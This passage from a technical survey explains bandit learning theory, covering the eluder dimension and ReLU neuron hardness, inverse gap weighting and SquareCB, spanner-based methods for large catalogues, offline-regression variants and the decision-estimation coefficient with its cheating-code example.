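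The argument so far has counted candidates and trials directly instead of relying on the eluder dimension, because when the eluder dimension is large, the regret bound is uninformative and the problem may be either hard or easy.

Removing the offset from the neuron gives an easy problem with a large eluder dimension:

f*(a) = max(0, θ·a)

Here a learner can try each coordinate vector and its negative. If θ₁ = 0.3, the action (1, 0, …, 0) scores 0.3 and the action (−1, 0, …, 0) scores 0. If θ₁ = −0.3, the two scores are swapped. If scores are exact, the learner can find every weight in 2d trials, which is 640 for d = 320.

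Yet the eluder dimension of this class is exponential in d, because the class contains a copy of the hard neuron at about half the height. If we keep only actions whose last coordinate is 0.69 and weight vectors whose last coordinate is −0.69, the product of the last coordinates is about −0.47, which acts as an offset. The reward is then about 0.53·max(0, u·v − 0.9), where u and v are the directions of the remaining d − 1 coordinates of a and θ. The longest sequence of surprises may consist entirely of these uninformative actions, but a learner can also try actions outside this set. The hard problem has no more informative actions to try, because every action on the sphere earns a reward under at most one candidate.

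Foster and Rakhlin analyse a flipped version, 1 − max(0, θ·a), in which half of all actions earn the maximum reward. They obtain regret of order √T times a polynomial in d, even though the eluder dimension is exponential in d.

*Stochastic Bandits with ReLU Neural Networks* (Xu, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) extends the positive result to a sum of k neurons without offsets, learned from noisy scores. The learner begins with random actions, which give rough estimates of each neuron's weights. Once the estimates are good enough to tell which neurons are active at the best action, the learner fixes that on/off pattern. The reward is then linear in dk features, so the learner switches to an optimistic linear method. Regret is of order √T, up to logarithms. The proof requires every neuron's weights to have length 1 and no two neurons to have nearly the same or nearly opposite weights, since the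 learner could not tell such neurons apart.

The random phase could be very long. Xu and colleagues' bound on the error in the weights shrinks only like n^(−1/8) after n trials, so halving it takes 256 times as many trials. For one neuron with ten features, guaranteeing an error of 0.1 would take roughly 10^33 trials if the theorem's unspecified constant is 1. The result describes how fast regret eventually grows and is no guide to the number of trials needed in practice.

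For neurons with an offset, the problem is also hard by other measures. Li and colleagues prove that the eluder dimension is at least (R/4ε)^(d/2) when the learner knows neither the weights nor the offset, where R limits their combined size. *A Unified Model and Dimension for Interactive Estimation* (2023) proves an exponential lower bound for its dissimilarity dimension, which is never larger than the eluder dimension. *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021) proves that the decision-estimation coefficient is exponentially large too.

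### Generalized rank and star number

Li and colleagues define the generalized rank of a function class as the smallest number of features that a generalized linear model with a given link function needs to represent every function in the class. For the ReLU neuron with an offset, the generalized rank is at most d + 1, but the eluder dimension is exponential in d.

The comparison reverses for parities, where an action is a list of d signs, each +1 or −1, and the reward is the product of the signs at an unknown set of positions. Representing all parities with an increasing link function takes at least 2^(d/2) − 1 features, which is more than 10^48 for d = 320, but the eluder dimension is at most d. If we write 0 for +1 and 1 for −1, multiplying signs becomes adding numbers and keeping only whether the total is odd or even. Parities are linear functions in this arithmetic, so an action can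 be surprising only if it is not a sum of earlier ones. A learner can find the unknown set with d trials, each with a single −1 at a different position. The reward is −1 if that position belongs to the set and +1 if it doesn't.

Without classes like this one, the regret bounds based on the eluder dimension would add nothing to those already known for generalized linear models.

Li and colleagues also compare the eluder dimension with the star number, a quantity from active learning, in which a learner chooses which examples to have labelled. In an eluder sequence, each function matches f* on all *earlier* actions but differs from it on its own action. The definition of the star number is the same except that each function must match f* on all the *other* actions, including later ones, so the star number is never larger than the eluder dimension.

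The star number can be much smaller than the eluder dimension. In the earlier example of n actions in a row, where rewards switch from 0 to 1 at an unknown point, the eluder dimension is n but the star number is 2. Moving the switch one place to the left or right changes the reward of only one action, a different one in each direction. Any move that changes a third action's reward also changes the reward of one of these two. But for ReLU neurons with an offset, the star number is itself exponential, because each candidate's reward can be positive at its own direction and 0 at all the others.

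If rewards take only two values, a large eluder dimension always comes from one of these patterns. Li and colleagues define the threshold dimension as the length of the longest sequence of actions in which each action is paired with a function that is right about all earlier actions and wrong about that action and all later ones. They prove that the eluder dimension is at least the larger of the star number and the threshold dimension, and at most 4 to the power of that larger number.

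The upper bound comes from Ramsey theory, the study of patterns that must appear in any large enough structure. We can colour each pair of actions in an eluder sequence blue if the earlier action's function is right about the later action, and red if it is wrong. Any long enough sequence must then contain a group of actions whose pairs are all the same colour. A blue group has the star pattern, and a red group has the threshold pattern. The group may be small, though, since an eluder sequence of a million actions is only guaranteed to contain a group of about ten.

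Even an exponential star number does not prove that a problem is hard. The neuron without an offset is not hard to learn, but its star number is also exponential, for the same reason that its eluder dimension is. Both quantities depend on a selected set of actions, and a learner may be able to get its information from other actions.

### A long search before fast learning

Some rewards are nearly flat far from the best action, which places them between a linear reward and one that is exactly 0 over most of the sphere. In *Statistical Complexity and Optimal Algorithms for Non-linear Ridge Bandits*, Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2024) study rewards of the form f(θ·a), where the learner knows the curve f but not the direction θ. They find that learning has two phases. In the first, which they call the burn-in period, the learner searches for an action with θ·a of at least 1/2. After that, it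 can treat the problem as linear if the curve is steep enough near the optimum.

Their main example is the cubic reward f(θ·a) = (θ·a)³, with noise of standard deviation 1. The smallest possible regret is of order

min( T, d³ + d√T )

up to logarithms. For d = 100, regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds for about a million rounds. It then hardly rises until about 100 million rounds, when the familiar d√T term overtakes the cost of the search.

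The first million rounds are slow because the signal is weak. In 100 dimensions, a random action typically has an inner product of about 0.1 with θ, and its cube is 0.001. The learner needs about a million trials to distinguish an average reward of 0.001 from 0 when the noise is 1. As the action improves, the curve becomes steeper, so further improvements are easier to detect. By the upper bound of Rajaraman and colleagues, more than three quarters of the search from 0.1 to 0.5 is spent raising the inner product to 0.2.

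Optimism handles this search badly. Using the standard confidence set, it can need on the order of d⁴ trials where d³ are enough, or 100 million instead of a million for d = 100. An optimistic learner always takes an action that could still earn the maximum reward of 1. In high dimensions, there are many directions nearly perpendicular to everything tried so far, and the weak signals take a long time to exclude them. The learner therefore keeps moving to fresh directions when it could build on one that is already slightly better than average. The same lower bound applies to methods that use a regression estimate and rely only on a guarantee of its average accuracy. (For optimism, the theorem assumes an unfavourable rule for breaking ties, and for regression it assumes an unfavourable estimator, so particular versions might do better.)

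Rajaraman and colleagues also prove a limit on how fast any learner can progress. If x is the inner product reached so far, x² can grow by at most order f(x)²/d per trial. For curves that are not symmetric, the larger of |f(x)| and |f(−x)| takes the place of f(x) in this limit. For the cubic curve, x² starts at around 1/d and grows by about 1/d⁴ per trial, so noticeable progress takes about d³ trials. For max(0, x − 0.9), f(x) is 0 all the way up to 0.9, so the limit is 0 too. The learner can then only wait for a lucky trial, which takes exponentially many attempts.

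### Deep networks

Any network class that includes a ReLU neuron with an offset also includes the hard rewards, so no algorithm can guarantee finding the best action in a reasonable number of trials for every reward such networks can represent. Changing the activation function does not easily avoid this problem. A leaky ReLU replaces the flat part with a gentle slope c, so a single neuron has no flat region, but two leaky neurons can cancel each other's slopes. If ℓ is the leaky ReLU, then ℓ(z) + c·ℓ(−z) is 0 for negative z and (1 − c²)z for positive z, which is a slightly scaled-down ReLU. Dong and colleagues conjecture that with more layers the same impossibility holds for a broader set of activation functions.

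General-purpose upper bounds for networks also require a number of trials that grows exponentially with the input dimension d. One common approach, the neural tangent kernel, approximates a wide network by a linear model with a very large number of features. According to Xu and colleagues, the best earlier bound of this type for one-layer ReLU networks gives regret of order T^((2d−1)/(2d)). The average loss then falls like T^(−1/(2d)), so with ten input dimensions, reducing it to 0.1 takes about 10^20 trials, ignoring constants.

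The same geometry can make learning hard even when the learner doesn't choose its own data. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (2025) derives a lower bound for ordinary regression from neurons that are active only on small caps at the edge of the input space. Each neuron reaches a height of 1 but adds little to the paper's measure of a function's complexity, so a function of low complexity can combine many of them. Missing one cap hardly affects prediction error, because few data points fall inside it, but in a bandit problem that cap can contain all the reward.

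The lower bounds concern the worst reward in the class, so they don't show that trial and error with deep networks must be slow in practice. Dong and colleagues start from the observation that reinforcement learning with neural network models can be very sample-efficient. A network with millions of parameters may represent a reward that rises steadily towards the best action from almost anywhere, in which case a learner can follow the slope. The neuron in this section is hard because nearly every trial returns 0. The same would happen with a language model that almost never produces the responses that earn a reward. How often early trials earn different rewards is therefore a better guide to whether trial and error will work than the number of parameters in the reward function.

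## Contextual bandits: unfamiliar contexts and catalogues with millions of items

Every learner fails on the hard rewards in the previous section. Optimism can also fail on problems that are easy for other learners, even with only two actions. Foster and Rakhlin give an example with N contexts. In every context, the good action earns ½ and the bad action earns 0. The function class contains this true reward function f* and N alternatives. The alternative fᵢ agrees with f* in every context except xᵢ, where it predicts 0 for the good action and 1 for the bad one.

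Suppose that scores are exact and each context arrives once. When xᵢ arrives, fᵢ has predicted every earlier reward correctly, so it is still in the confidence set, however narrow the learner makes that set. Under fᵢ the bad action would earn 1, which is more than any function predicts for the good action. The optimistic learner therefore takes the bad action and earns 0. That result is evidence against fᵢ but gives no information about the alternative for the next context, so the learner repeats the mistake. After N contexts it has earned nothing, while the good action would have earned N/2, or 500,000 over a million contexts.

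More data don't help, because each alternative is wrong in only one context and the learner can't test it before that context arrives. If we count each pair of context and action as one action, the learner can't predict a new context from earlier ones, so the eluder dimension is at least N, while log|F| is only about 14 for a million contexts. Drawing the contexts at random changes little. About 63% of them appear at least once in N draws, and each adds ½ to the regret on its first appearance.

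Yet a learner that takes the good action in every new context never loses more than 1 in total. If f* is the true function, this learner loses nothing. If fᵢ is true, the good action earns 0 instead of ½ when xᵢ first appears, so the learner loses 1, recognises fᵢ and switches actions in that context. The optimistic learner loses ½ in each new context to get information that the good action would reveal without that loss, whereas in the earlier example of a spike in an unknown direction, no learner could rule out the spike faster than the optimistic one.

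### Inverse gap weighting

Optimism goes wrong because a single function out of a million can determine the choice. Inverse gap weighting, which Abe and Long introduced in 1999, instead starts from one estimate f̂ of the rewards in the current context. If â is the action with the highest estimate, the learner draws its action at random with probabilities

p(a) = 1 / ( λ + 2γ·( f̂(â) − f̂(a) ) )

The gap f̂(â) − f̂(a) is how far action a's estimate falls below the highest one. A larger γ makes the learner favour high estimates more strongly, and λ, which lies between 1 and K, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

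Suppose three actions have estimates of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, and γ is 10. The gaps are 0, 0.1 and 0.5, so the probabilities are 1/λ, 1/(λ+2) and 1/(λ+10). They add up to 1 when λ is about 1.58, which makes them 63%, 28% and 9%. Raising γ to 100 changes them to 94%, 5% and 1%.

The learner takes an action with gap g with probability at most 1/(2γg). If the estimates are right, taking it loses g, so the action adds at most 1/(2γ) to the expected loss per round, however large g is. But its probability never reaches 0, so the learner will eventually try an action it underrates, which a greedy learner may never do.

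Foster and Rakhlin prove that, for any estimates and any true rewards,

expected loss in a round ≤ K/γ + γ · Σₐ p(a)·( f̂(a) − f*(a) )²

The sum is the expected squared error of the estimate on the action the learner draws. The learner can therefore lose more than K/γ in a round only if its estimates are wrong for actions it is likely to take, and its own trials will correct those errors.

To prove this, write a* for the truly best action and split the loss from taking action a into three parts:

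[ f̂(â) − f̂(a) ] + [ f̂(a) − f*(a) ] + [ f*(a*) − f̂(â) ]

The first part, averaged over the learner's draw, is the regret from exploring if the estimates are right. Each of the K − 1 actions other than â contributes at most 1/(2γ), so the total is at most (K − 1)/(2γ).

The second part is how much the learner overrates the actions it takes. Its average is at most e, the square root of the expected squared error, and e is at most 1/(2γ) + γe²/2.

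The third part covers the danger that the learner underrates a* and so rarely tries it. Let g be the gap of a*, and let Δ = f*(a*) − f̂(a*) be the amount by which the learner underrates it. The third part is then Δ − g. By the same kind of inequality as before,

Δ ≤ γ·p(a*)·Δ²/2 + 1/( 2γ·p(a*) )

Since 1/p(a*) equals λ + 2γg, the last term is λ/(2γ) + g. The two g's cancel, which leaves at most K/(2γ) plus γ/2 times the expected squared error. Adding the three parts gives the result.

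The cancellation explains the shape of the formula for p. A larger error can go unnoticed when an action is tried less often, and the rule lets trials become rarer only in proportion to the gap that such an error would have to overcome. The next section introduces the decision-estimation coefficient, which generalizes this argument.

### SquareCB

SquareCB, an algorithm by Foster and Rakhlin, applies inverse gap weighting in every round with an up-to-date estimate. Adding up the inequality over T rounds gives

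Regret ≤ KT/γ + γ·Est

where Est is the total expected squared error of the estimates over all rounds. The choice γ = √(KT/Est) makes the two terms equal, and the regret is then at most 2√(KT·Est).

Any regression method can supply the estimates. For a finite class, one suitable method predicts with a weighted average of all the functions in F, where a function's weight falls exponentially with its total squared error so far. It keeps Est to the order of log|F|, leaving out the allowance for the probability of failure, whatever the order of the contexts. The regret is therefore

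Regret ≲ √( KT log|F| )

which Foster and Rakhlin describe as the best possible rate of this form. The inequality for a single round needs no assumption about the rewards. Realizability comes in only through the regression, because the bound on Est requires F to contain f*.

In the example with a million contexts, all but one of the functions predict ½ for the good action and 0 for the bad one in any new context, so their average is almost exactly right. If we set Est to log|F|, γ is about 380. The learner then takes the bad action about once in 380 rounds and loses about 1,300 over a million rounds, compared with 500,000 for optimism.

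SquareCB's regret bound does not depend on the number of contexts, N. Running a separate bandit for each context gives regret √(KNT), and SquareCB replaces the N with log|F|. Occasional random exploration also removes N, but its regret still grows like T^(2/3), because when it explores it tries hopeless actions as often as promising ones.

SquareCB is included in Meta's Pearl library and in Vowpal Wabbit, the learning system behind Azure Personalizer. Foster and Rakhlin also list deployments of SquareCB or its exploration rule at Uber, Adyen and Expedia.

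However, SquareCB needs about K·log|F|/ε² trials to reach an average loss of ε, so the number of trials still grows in proportion to the number of actions, K. With a million actions, log|F| = 20 and ε = 0.1, that is 2 × 10^9 trials. No algorithm can avoid the factor K without an assumption about how the rewards of different actions are related, as the earlier example with one rewarding action among a million shows. Generalizing across contexts is easier than generalizing across actions because the learner is judged only on the contexts that arrive, and it collects data on exactly those, whereas its choice of action is compared with the best one, which it may never have tried.

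Similar or identical actions make the problem worse. Suppose the catalogue in the numerical example lists the third action, with its estimate of 0.3, a thousand times. With γ = 10, λ rises to about 992. The thousand copies get 99.8% of the probability, and the learner chooses the best-looking action only about once in a thousand rounds.

### A few actions that span the catalogue

To remove K, Zhu, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *Contextual Bandits with Large Action Spaces*, assume that rewards are linear in known features of the action:

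f*(x, a) = φ(x, a)·g*(x)

Here φ(x, a) is a list of d features, and g*(x) is a list of weights that can depend on the context x in any way the function class allows. For news articles, φ could be an embedding, a list of numbers that a pre-trained language model computes from the text. The weights g*(x) would describe what the reader likes, and the learner could fit them with a neural network.

LinUCB, by contrast, uses the same weights in every context. The example with N contexts fits the new model if each of the two actions gets its own feature, so optimism can fail even when rewards are linear in the action features.

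The theory requires the available actions to span all d directions in every context, in addition to the usual limit on the length of the vectors. For example, if all articles available to some readers had the same reading level, trials with those readers could not separate the effect of reading level from a constant.

The learner explores with a barycentric spanner, a set of d actions chosen so that every action's feature vector is a weighted sum of the spanner's feature vectors, with weights between −C and C for some small C. The ten articles with coordinate vectors form a spanner with C = 1. The nearly parallel vectors (1, 0) and (0.99, 0.14) from the linear case would make a poor spanner, because writing (0, 1) as a weighted sum of them requires weights of about −7 and 7.

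To find a spanner, we can start with any d linearly independent actions and calculate the volume of the box that their feature vectors span. We swap one of these actions for another whenever doing so would multiply the volume by more than C. Each weight is a ratio of two such volumes, so once no such swap remains, all weights lie between −C and C. To look for a swap, we find the action whose feature vector has the largest inner product with a given vector. Fast search methods for large databases can do this without going through every item.

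SpannerGreedy, the simpler of two algorithms by Zhu and colleagues, usually takes the action with the highest estimated reward and occasionally takes a random member of the spanner. Its regret grows like T^(2/3). If the features do not depend on the context, the learner can compute the spanner once and reuse it.

The second algorithm, SpannerIGW, adds inverse gap weighting. A plain spanner may contain terrible actions, since it takes only their features into account. SpannerIGW therefore first divides each feature vector by √(1 + η·gap), where η plays a role similar to γ. Bad-looking actions then have short vectors and add little volume, so the spanner favours actions that are informative without being too costly. The learner applies inverse gap weighting to the d members of this spanner and the top-rated action. With ten features, it draws from at most 11 actions in each round, however large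 the catalogue. For a finite class, the regret is of order

d·√( T log|F| )

With log|F| = 20, reaching an average loss of 0.1 now takes about 2 × 10^5 trials instead of 2 × 10^9. An ideal choice of exploratory actions would reduce the factor d to √d, but finding it is computationally intractable in general. A later section describes SpannerSampling, which extends the idea to language models.

### Experiments with large catalogues

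Zhu and colleagues tested both algorithms on text datasets that they turned into bandit problems with rewards of 0 or 1. In the first problem, the context is the text before and after a mention of a concept, and the learner has to name the concept. There are 14,031 concepts with 50 features each, and the test ran for 2.8 million rounds. The baselines were SquareCB and ε-greedy, which explores with uniformly random actions. The table gives 90% confidence intervals for the number of rewarded choices per 1,000 rounds, averaged over the whole run.

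| Method | Weights linear in the context | Weights from a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | 5.0–6.3 | 7.2–8.5 |
| SpannerGreedy | 6.3–7.1 | 6.7–8.3 |
| SquareCB | 7.6–8.6 | 10.4–11.3 |
| SpannerIGW | 8.8–9.7 | 11.2–12.2 |
| Supervised learner | 31.2–31.3 | 36.7–36.8 |

Always naming the same concept would earn about 0.07. SpannerIGW was the best bandit learner, but its lead over SquareCB was modest, and with a neural network their intervals just overlap. Using inverse gap weighting rather than simpler exploration mattered more than using a spanner rather than the full list of actions. The supervised learner, which Zhu and colleagues included as an upper reference point, earned about three times as much as the best bandit learner.

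The regret bounds guarantee almost nothing at this scale. Even SpannerIGW's bound allows an average loss of about 0.03 times the square root of the regression method's total error, ignoring constants, while the supervised learner received a reward of only 0.037 per round. The evidence that the method is useful in practice therefore comes from the measured rewards.

In a second test, Zhu and colleagues isolated the effect of redundant actions by adding copies of one concept to a version of the dataset with 311 concepts. SquareCB earned 12.2 to 12.6 rewards per 100 rounds without copies, 10.2 to 10.6 with 256 copies, and 8.3 to 8.6 with 1,024. SpannerIGW earned 12.6 to 13.0 regardless of the number of copies, and with the same random seed its output was numerically identical. A copy has the same features as the original, so it adds no new direction to explore.

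The largest test used Amazon product descriptions as contexts and 2,812,281 item tags as actions, with 800 features per tag. It ran for only about 1.7 million rounds, so a learner that treated the tags as unrelated could not have tried every tag. Zhu and colleagues ran only SpannerGreedy on this dataset. It earned an average reward of 0.104 when choosing one tag per round.

Zhu and colleagues also let SpannerGreedy choose five tags per round, three of them for exploration, to match an earlier test by Sen and colleagues (2021). SpannerGreedy earned a reward of about 0.44, while the best result from Sen and colleagues' tree-based method was roughly 0.19. SpannerGreedy was slower, taking 160 milliseconds per decision compared with about 8. Zhu and colleagues attribute the higher reward to the embeddings. The two methods differ in their features as well as in how they explore, so the comparison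 is better evidence for good action features than for spanners.

### When there are no good action features

Without useful features for the actions, the learner can aim for less than the single best action. Smooth regret compares the learner with the best distribution that is spread over many actions. Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Taming the Monster Every Context*, define this benchmark using a base distribution μ over the actions and a number h between 0 and 1. No action can have more than 1/h times its probability under μ. If μ is uniform over a million articles and h is 1/1,000, no article can have a probability above 1/1,000, so the best allowed distribution picks uniformly at random from the 1,000 best articles for the given reader.

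Zhu and Mineiro showed in 2022 that a learner can keep smooth regret to the order of

√( T log|F| / h )

so 1/h takes the place of K, and h = 1/K brings back ordinary regret. In the example, an average loss of 0.1 relative to the benchmark takes about 2 × 10^6 trials. The rate is optimal, and it requires no relationship between the features of different actions.

The guarantee is weak when the benchmark earns much less than the best article. If the best article earns 0.95 and the top thousand average 0.9, competing with that average instead of the best article gives up only another 0.05. But if one article earns 1 and the rest earn 0, the benchmark earns 0.001, and a learner that never finds the good article loses almost nothing by this measure. The method therefore relies on μ giving a reasonable share of its probability to good actions. If μ is a base model's distribution over responses,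 the limit of 1/h is a cap on the coverage coefficient, which appears in later sections.

Aouali still compares the learner with the single best action, relying instead on his assumption of shared hidden factors. The learner has features for the context but not for the actions, so each action has its own weights on the context features, and the hidden factors link the weights of different actions. The learner uses posterior sampling in two steps, first drawing the factors and then drawing each action's weights given those factors.

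This structure also saves memory. With a million actions and ten context features, tracking how the actions' weights vary together takes on the order of 10^14 numbers, but using 100 shared factors reduces this to about 10^8. Aouali's bound applies to regret averaged over rewards drawn from the assumed model, so it gives little assurance if the model describes the catalogue badly.

### Refitting the model only a few times

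SquareCB and SpannerIGW update their estimates after every round and need the regression to stay accurate for contexts in any order. Ordinary machine-learning software fits a function to a batch of data, and the fit is accurate on average for new data of the same kind. Simchi-Levi and Xu showed that this offline regression is enough for K unrelated actions if the contexts are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Their learner works in epochs, each twice as long as the last, and refits the reward function only at the start of each epoch, using data from the previous one. A million rounds therefore require about 20 fits.

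The learner uses only the previous epoch's data because it followed a fixed rule throughout that epoch, which makes the data a proper random sample. Data pooled across epochs would not be such a sample, since later choices depend on earlier rewards.

Qin and Zhang extend this approach to large action spaces. In each round, their algorithm chooses a distribution p over actions that keeps two quantities small for every benchmark choice. One is the estimated reward that p gives up relative to the benchmark. The other, divided by γ, measures how much two reward functions could disagree about the benchmark's reward while making similar predictions for actions drawn from p. The regret is of order

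√( D·T·log|F| )

up to further logarithms. For unrelated actions D is K, for rewards linear in d action features it is d, and for smooth regret it is 1/h. For generalized linear rewards, D is d times the square of the ratio between the link function's steepest and shallowest slopes. As in SpannerIGW, the weights on the action features can depend on the context in any way that the function class allows. Qin and Zhang give the first algorithms that need only about log T offline fits for smooth regret and for generalized linear rewards of this kind.

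In the linear case, D = d improves on SpannerIGW, whose regret corresponds to d², but the search is harder. Qin and Zhang's general procedure searches for actions that maximise an expression with squares and products of the features, whereas the search in SpannerIGW reduces to weighted sums.

Their analysis also bounds the regret in each context, whereas most earlier proofs of this type bounded only the average over contexts. Qin and Zhang speculate that this could help to guarantee the quality of treatment for every patient. However, the bound for a context depends on how well the regression fits that context, and offline regression controls the error only on average. The regression may still fit a rare type of patient poorly, which would weaken the guarantee for those patients.

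The method tolerates some departures from its assumptions. If an adversary alters the rewards in C rounds, log|F| in the bound becomes log|F| + C. When log|F| is 20, 100 altered rewards raise the bound by a factor of about 2.4. If the distribution of contexts shifts over time, but no context ever becomes more than twice as likely as under some fixed distribution, the bound grows by a factor of about 2.8.

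All these methods assume that the learner sees the reward of the action it takes. *Efficient Contextual Partial Monitoring with General Function Approximation* (Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) extends inverse gap weighting to some problems where the learner does not see it. In one experiment, a service answers each prompt with either a cheap language model or an expensive one that the experiment treats as always correct. Only a call to the expensive model reveals whether the cheap model's answer was right, so the service has to pay for that call to find out, even when the cheap answer would probably have been good enough. Balagopalan and colleagues report that their method outperformed the earlier approaches they tested on this task.

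## Actions that reveal information: the decision-estimation coefficient

Optimism and inverse gap weighting both concentrate on actions that may earn a high reward. But sometimes the most useful action is one that is certain to earn a low reward, because the learner can use that reward to work out which action earns a high one. Foster and Rakhlin give an example, known as the cheating code, in which optimism needs vastly more trials than necessary.

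### The cheating code

Suppose a learner has K = 2^20 ordinary actions, about a million, each labeled with a 20-digit binary number. Their rewards lie between 0 and 1 and are unrelated to one another. The learner also has 20 cheating actions, one for each digit. A cheating action earns −1 if its digit is 1 in the best ordinary action's number, and 0 otherwise. If the best action is number 5, written in binary as 17 zeros followed by 101, two cheating actions earn −1 and the other 18 earn 0.

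With exact scores, the learner can try each cheating action once, read off the number of the best action and take that action from then on. If the scores have noise with standard deviation 1, it has to repeat each test. After 50 trials of one cheating action, the average score has a standard error of about 0.14, so it falls on the wrong side of −½ with probability 0.0002. The 20 tests take 1,000 trials and identify the best action with probability 99.6%. Each trial loses at most 2, so the search adds at most 2,000 to the regret, and the learner loses nothing afterwards if it has identified the best action.

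An optimistic learner never runs these tests, because no function in the class gives a cheating action a reward above 0, while an ordinary action might earn up to 1 until its own trials show otherwise. It searches only the ordinary actions, so its regret is of order √(KT), or about 10 million over 10^8 rounds. Posterior sampling has the same problem, because no function it could draw makes a cheating action the best.

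Inverse gap weighting tries cheating actions no more often than any other action that looks bad. With a million ordinary actions to explore, about one in 50,000 exploratory trials uses a cheating action.

A rule that always tested the last 20 actions would solve this problem but waste trials on most others. The right way to explore depends on the function class, so Foster and Rakhlin use the class to decide how to explore.

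### A game against the worst-case reward function

At the start of a round, the learner has an estimate f̂ of the reward function and has to choose probabilities p for its actions. The decision-estimation coefficient, or DEC, is the value of a game in which an opponent sees p and then picks the true reward function f from the class F:

DEC(F, f̂) = min over p, max over f in F, of the average over a drawn from p of

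[ max_b f(b) − f(a) ] − γ·( f(a) − f̂(a) )²

The first bracket is the regret of action a if f is the true function. The opponent wants it to be large.

The squared term measures how much trying a would reveal about the error in f̂. If f and f̂ predict the same reward for a, trying a does not help distinguish them, and the term is zero. If they predict very different rewards, the trial exposes the error, and the term lowers the opponent's score. To win, the opponent needs a function under which p does badly but which agrees with f̂ on the actions the learner is likely to take.

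The number γ sets how much regret the learner will accept in return for information. A larger γ gives information more weight, which lowers the DEC but also increases the weight on estimation error in the regret bound below.

For example, suppose two unrelated actions each have an estimated reward of 0.5, and γ = 10. The learner's best choice is to take each with probability ½. The opponent's best reply is to set one reward to 0.55 and the other to 0.45. The learner then loses 0.1 half of the time, or 0.05 on average. The estimate is wrong by 0.05 on both actions, so the credit is 10 × 0.0025 = 0.025. The value of the game is the loss minus the credit, 0.05 − 0.025 = 0.025. Larger errors would increase the credit by more than they increased the loss.

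The DEC of the class, DEC(F), is the value for the least favourable estimate f̂. We need only consider estimates that are weighted averages of functions in F, because Foster and Rakhlin show that other estimates never make the game harder.

### The Estimation-to-Decisions algorithm

The algorithm that goes with the DEC, Estimation-to-Decisions or E2D, repeats three steps:

1. Fit an estimate f̂ₜ to the scores so far, using any suitable regression method.
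2. Solve the game for f̂ₜ to get the probabilities pₜ.
3. Draw an action from pₜ and observe its score.

The regret bound follows almost directly from the definition. The expected loss in round t equals

( expected loss − γ·expected squared error of f̂ₜ ) + γ·expected squared error of f̂ₜ

Since f* belongs to F, it is one of the functions that the opponent could have picked, so the part in parentheses is at most the value of the game. Adding up T rounds gives

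Regret ≤ T·DEC(F) + γ·Est

where Est is again the total expected squared error of the estimates, which is of order log|F| for a finite class. Realizability matters twice in this argument, once because f* must be among the opponent's options and once for the bound on Est.

For many classes the DEC has the form D/γ, where D reflects how much exploration the class requires. The best choice of γ then gives regret of at most 2√(D·T·Est), so reaching an average loss of ε takes on the order of D·log|F|/ε² trials.

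The learner doesn't have to solve the game exactly. E2D can use any p that provably keeps the opponent's payoff below some value, and that value then replaces the DEC in the bound. With contexts, the learner solves the game for the context it sees, and the bound uses the largest DEC over all contexts. SquareCB is the special case in which the actions are unrelated.

Foster and Rakhlin also analyze optimism in this game. They prove that if the opponent may only choose functions still in the learner's confidence set, the optimistic action limits the value of the game to at most that action's upper confidence bound minus its estimated reward, plus 1/(4γ). Optimism therefore does well when the gap between the bound and the estimate shrinks quickly, although it usually isn't the best strategy in the game.

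Posterior sampling is connected to the DEC through a version of the game with the order of play reversed. If the opponent first announces a probability distribution over reward functions and the learner then chooses p, the value stays the same under mild conditions, by the minimax theorem. Any proof that a learner can do well against every such distribution therefore also bounds the DEC, even if it doesn't produce a p for the original game. Posterior sampling gives a bound of K/(4γ) in this way.

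### The coefficient for particular function classes

For K unrelated actions whose rewards can be any numbers, the DEC is exactly (K−1)/(4γ). If the opponent makes action a* the best and sets all rewards as harmfully as it can, the value is

f̂(a*) − Σₐ p(a)·f̂(a) + 1/(4γ·p(a*)) − 1/(4γ)

If we average this over a* drawn from p, the first two terms cancel and the third averages to K/(4γ). Some a* must therefore give at least (K−1)/(4γ), whatever p the learner chooses. Inverse gap weighting, with 2γ in place of γ, makes the value the same for every a*, so the opponent can't get more than (K−1)/(4γ).

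For linear rewards with d features, the DEC is of order d/γ. The learner first needs to explore all directions evenly. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved that some distribution over actions keeps φ(a)ᵀΣ⁻¹φ(a) at or below d for every action a, where Σ is the average of φφᵀ under that distribution. With the ten coordinate articles, drawing each with probability 1/10 is enough, because Σ is then one tenth of the identity matrix and the expression equals ten times the squared length of φ(a). Shifting this distribution towards actions with high estimates gives the d/γ bound. SpannerIGW approximates this ideal way of exploring.

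In the cheating code, the learner can take the action that f̂ rates highest with probability 1 − ε, and a random cheating action with probability ε. If f has the same best action as f̂, the learner loses at most 2ε on average. If it has a different one, the two actions' numbers differ in at least one digit, so f and f̂ disagree by 1 about at least one cheating action. The learner takes that action with probability ε/20. The loss is at most 2 and the credit at least γε/20, and they cancel when ε = 40/γ. The DEC is therefore at most 80/γ, or 4·log₂K/γ in general. With γ = 4,000, for example, the learner would spend 1% of its rounds on cheating actions and lose at most 0.02 per round beyond what estimation error explains. (This calculation covers estimates f̂ that belong to F. Averages of functions need a slightly different p.)

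The regret of E2D on the cheating code is then of order √(log₂K · T · log|F|). If F contains just one function for each possible best action, log|F| is about 14, and with the constants above, it takes roughly 450,000 trials to bring the average loss down to 0.1. Treating the actions as unrelated takes on the order of 10^8 trials. Running the tests first and then stopping takes only 20,000, because the regret never exceeds 2,000. Foster and Rakhlin mention a refinement of E2D that also has regret of order log₂K.

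The DEC can fall more slowly than 1/γ. Suppose actions are points in a d-dimensional space and the rewards of any two points differ by at most the distance between them. A learner can cover the space with a grid and treat the grid points as unrelated actions. A finer grid loses less reward between its points but takes longer to explore. The best grid gives a DEC of order γ^(−1/(d+1)) and regret of order T^((d+1)/(d+2)), which Foster and Rakhlin say no algorithm can improve. Ignoring constants, reducing the average regret per trial to 0.1 takes 10^4 trials in two dimensions and 10^12 in ten.

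The DEC also separates easy ReLU problems from hard ones. One easy case is the flipped neuron without an offset, 1 − max(0, θ·a), where θ has length at most 1. Its DEC is at most of order d⁴/γ, up to powers of the logarithms of d and γ, even though its eluder dimension is exponential. The bound comes from results by Lattimore that apply to every concave reward function whose slope is at most 1. A concave function has no separate peaks, so the reward can't all lie in a narrow region that a learner might miss.

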